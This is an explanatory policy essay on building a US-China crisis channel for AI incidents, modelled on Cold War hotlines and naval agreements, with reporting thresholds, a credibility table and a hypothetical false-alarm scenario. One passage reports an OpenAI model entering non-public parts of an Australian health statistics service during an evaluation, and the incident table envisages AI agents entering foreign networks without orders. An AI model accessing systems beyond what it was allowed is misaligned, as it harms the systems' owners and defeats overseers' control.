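The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each leader wrote in his own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty or badly translated remark. The link used a commercially available cipher machine, so neither side had to reveal its own codes. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would have noticed a fault long before a crisis.

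The best evidence that the Washington-Moscow hotline helped comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have taken the aircraft for an American intervention, though nobody can show that they would have. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

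The hotline also carried falsehoods. When President Jimmy Carter protested over the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, who had just killed its leader.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft routinely harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier.

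The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required U.S. and Soviet ships watching each other's navy to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. The two navies also agreed on signals and on advance notice of dangerous exercises. They handled complaints through naval attachés and at a yearly meeting, away from the press. CNAS (2021) counts the agreement among the steps the superpowers took to avoid miscalculation.

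American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters with the Soviet navy after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the two fleets had more than 100 ships in the Mediterranean and shadowed each other without a serious collision. The agreement wasn't the only reason for the improvement, since relations were also better in 1972 than in 1967, but the yearly meetings held under it continued even when relations became much worse in the early 1980s. Captains had a personal interest in rules that protected their ships, and they could see every day whether the other side was following them.

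The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could not stop a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have copied parts of this system with much less success. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

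China has also refused contact openly. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

Chinese officials may stay silent because they need instructions from the party leadership, or because refusing a call is an easy way to punish the United States. Some Chinese analysts also compare crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver, because American ships and aircraft may operate near China more often if they can do so with less risk. The Soviet Union had less reason to think this way, because its navy operated close to American ships and faced the same danger.

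Contact between rivals has sometimes worked. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and told him that none was coming. But both men had time to prepare, unlike in a sudden collision.

### What an AI incident channel would need

A communication link between two states is little use if their officials disagree about when to use it. EconoTimes reports a warning from Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria for when the two sides should notify each other, one could misread a technical event as an attack.

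An article in Lawfare suggests the hotline and the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 as models. The agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Defining an incident by its danger rather than its cause would suit AI well, because in the first ten minutes nobody may know whether software, a broken sensor or a hacker is to blame.

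A threshold based on the danger of war would also avoid some political disputes. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report a foreign chatbot that spreads criticism of the party, but American officials would hardly accept that as an incident.

Less urgent events would need rules that allow more time to respond. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. That posed no risk of war, but an identical intrusion into a Chinese military network might have, even if no American official had ordered it. The table gives one possible set of rules.

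| Event | Who reports it | How fast | What the report says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault makes nuclear forces, or conventional forces near them, move or go on alert | Military duty officers | Within 10 minutes | A fault is suspected, what the forces are doing, when the next message will come |
| An AI agent enters the other country's military or power network without orders | Cyber agency, once the company or military unit has told it | Within an hour | Which network, when it began, how to stop it |
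| Researchers find a dangerous flaw likely to affect models in both countries | Technical agencies | Within days | The flaw in general terms, and any remedy |
| A model misbehaves inside a laboratory with no effect outside | Nobody | – | – |

Duty officers could meet a ten-minute limit only if their leaders had approved the wording in advance. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a precedent, the round-the-clock Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The United States and China would also need matching institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs bodies that can define thresholds and speak with enough authority for an agreement to last. A channel run by finance officials would lose minutes passing a military alert to someone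 else.

The receiver also has to decide whether to believe a report. Suppose an American command thinks a fault and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and China would report a real fault 90 per cent of the time. How much the report should reassure the command then depends on how often China would send the same message to cover an attack.

| Chance that an attacker would send the same message | Chance that it is a fault, after the message |
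|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% |

False reports are easy to send, so the true figure may be close to the one in the top row. A report is more credible when the sender also does something that would spoil an attack, such as turning its ships around or halting its missile launchers in the open, where satellites can see them.

In the middle row, the chance of a fault would also change if no message came, falling from 50 per cent to about 13. A channel that one side ignores could therefore be worse than no channel, because the other side would treat a delay as evidence against a fault even if an officer was only waiting for permission. An automatic acknowledgement would at least show that the message had arrived.

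A report should never oblige the receiver to lower its defences, since an attacker would then have a strong reason to lie. Officers should also be able to withdraw a mistaken report without penalty, or they will wait until they are certain before reporting. Suspicious reports could go to a private yearly review like the one the two navies held. A government caught lying would find it harder to convince anyone in the next crisis, but that probably would not deter one that had already decided on war.

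### A false alarm during a naval crisis

An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). A simple software fault could leave just as little time.

Suppose American and Chinese warships face each other near a disputed reef. After an update, a Chinese warning program misidentifies a group of American surveillance drones as cruise missiles heading towards a coastal base that houses mobile nuclear missiles.

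| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program reports 12 incoming missiles |
| 2 | Radar operators see only slow aircraft, but the base commander sends the launchers out of their shelters as a precaution |
| 5 | American analysts see the launchers moving |
| 7 | A Chinese duty officer sends a standard message: suspected warning fault, launchers moving as a precaution, no launch order, next message in 10 minutes |
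| 8 | The American terminal acknowledges receipt |
| 12 | American officers find no other sign of an attack and reply that they have fired no missiles and that the drones are turning back |
| 17 | Chinese radar shows the drones leaving, and a second message withdraws the alarm |
| 60 | The launchers return to their shelters |

Without the message at minute 7, the Americans would see nuclear launchers dispersing during a confrontation. They might put bombers on alert, and Chinese officers could take that as proof the alarm was real. The same could happen if the duty officer had to ask Beijing for permission and waited 40 minutes for an answer. Judging by what happened in 2001 and 2023, that is quite likely.

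The message does not identify which program failed or why, but the Americans know where their drones were, so they could guess what had confused the program and perhaps confuse it again on purpose. Chinese leaders would have to decide in advance that avoiding a war was worth revealing the weakness, because a duty officer could not make that choice in seven minutes.

### A shared definition of human control

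Governments could define human control by what it excludes, without describing their launch procedures. They could, for example, agree that no software may issue a valid launch order and that a person must decide to launch after learning of the event that prompts it. The second requirement would rule out a system that a leader switches on beforehand to retaliate automatically. Existing pledges do not make clear whether such a system is allowed. By accepting this requirement, a state would reveal only that it has no such system.

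*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes "firebreaks", technical barriers that stop an action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. Early-warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, and states would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. Requiring a physical gap is a clearer rule than requiring "meaningful human control", but it would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a mistaken AI summary.

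A shared definition is worth having even if nobody can inspect for compliance, because officers and legislators in each country could hold their own government to it. At first, it would do little to ease a rival's fears.

### A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command

The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists several proposals, including human control of consequential cyberattacks and "redlining nuclear systems", a pledge not to disrupt another state's nuclear command, control and communications.

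A pledge not to attack the systems that connect leaders to their nuclear forces serves both sides, since a leader who loses contact with those forces may fear that an attack has begun. It is also hard to keep. Few militaries would promise to spare a satellite in wartime if it also directed conventional forces. Spying creates another problem, because a program planted to copy data may look the same as one that can shut down a network. A state would also have to tell rivals which systems are off limits, which would give them something close to a list of targets.

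A narrower promise is more likely to succeed. States could agree never to disrupt links that carry only nuclear orders, and to bar autonomous hacking tools from any network that appears to belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If a tool entered one by accident, its owner could report it through the incident channel. Cheating would still be almost impossible to detect until someone used the access they had gained, so no prudent government would relax its cyber defences because of the pledge.

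### Safety reviews and testing methods

A state can review the safety of its nuclear systems on its own. The United States carried out a "fail-safe" review of its nuclear command and weapons in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Reviewers could check whether AI has entered a warning system through an ordinary software update, and whether officers can still work without the AI. Parallel reviews by rivals have a precedent in the 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

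This proposal depends least on trust, because a state becomes safer even if its rival does nothing. But it does little to reassure the rival, which learns only that a review took place. In his September article, Kimball also asks for independent audits and regular reports by military officials, and in his July remarks he suggests that states report to a standing group of governmental experts. Nuclear-armed states are likely to accept reports about general policy well before they accept audits.

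Rivals can share testing methods more easily than results. *MAD problem* suggests that the United States and China could adopt common measures of dangerous behaviour while keeping their findings private. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who notes that data used to monitor AI safety is hard to separate from information that helps developers. Withholding results reduces the risk of helping a rival's developers, but neither side then learns whether the other's models passed.

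Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes AI's commercial origins as an advantage. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so an agreement could refer to those without involving classified programmes. This works for a general language model that summarises reports, but the public tests would reveal little about software trained on secret missile data.

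### Unofficial talks and the Rome appeal

Experts can discuss subjects that officials avoid. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, says that Chinese and American scientists and policy specialists have been meeting quietly for several years to discuss loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, terminology and confidence-building measures. These experts can try out a definition of an "incident" and drop it without embarrassing anyone. However, they have no power to make a duty officer answer the telephone, and Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says that nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

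Scientists have also appealed publicly to governments. About 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic leaders attended a three-day conference in July 2026, held mostly at Castel Gandolfo near Rome (Catholic Culture, *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*). On 16 July, more than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). The declaration reads in part, "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (quoted in Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*).

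Kimball, who spoke at the conference, says the appeal urged governments to act with help from AI developers and researchers. The appeal is not binding, and the disarmament it calls for would require far more of governments than an incident channel would. Its signatories can keep the subject in public view, but they cannot make rival armed forces cooperate.

### Could warnings take the place of limits?

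Leaders may announce a hotline because it is easier than limiting anything, and then treat the problem as solved. In the two Cold War cases, however, larger agreements soon followed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and signed their first limits on strategic missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Better relations probably produced all four agreements, so the timing shows only that the modest measures did not prevent the larger ones. India and Pakistan have a military hotline but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals.

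In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Bugos (2023) regards crisis lines, definitions and declarations as a foundation for later agreements. Bugos thought in May 2023 that states could probably achieve them within five years. More than three years later, the United States and China still have no published definition of an incident.

Talks may also reward delay. A government that is behind can prolong them while it catches up, and one that cuts off contact can ask for something in return for restoring it. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. But an incident channel doesn't require the United States to pause, so China gains no extra time by dragging out talks about it. The objection is stronger if American officials offer chips to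 get China to answer calls on the channel. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would avoid this by making the dialogue a regular exchange between technical experts, in which neither side trades concessions.

A modest agreement can also go out of date. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that if the two countries focus only on what they can agree on today, they may end up with rules that no longer fit the technology. Perry World House thinks this worry is often overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology much more slowly than companies develop it. A yearly review would be a low-effort precaution in either case.

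The fear that an opponent will learn too much is harder to address. Fixed message forms can leave out causes and technical details, but every report of a fault reveals that the fault exists and roughly how long the sender took to notice it. A state can limit this by reporting only events that the other side can already see, such as launchers leaving their shelters. But it would then give no warning of a hidden fault, even one that might cause a more dangerous alarm a week later.
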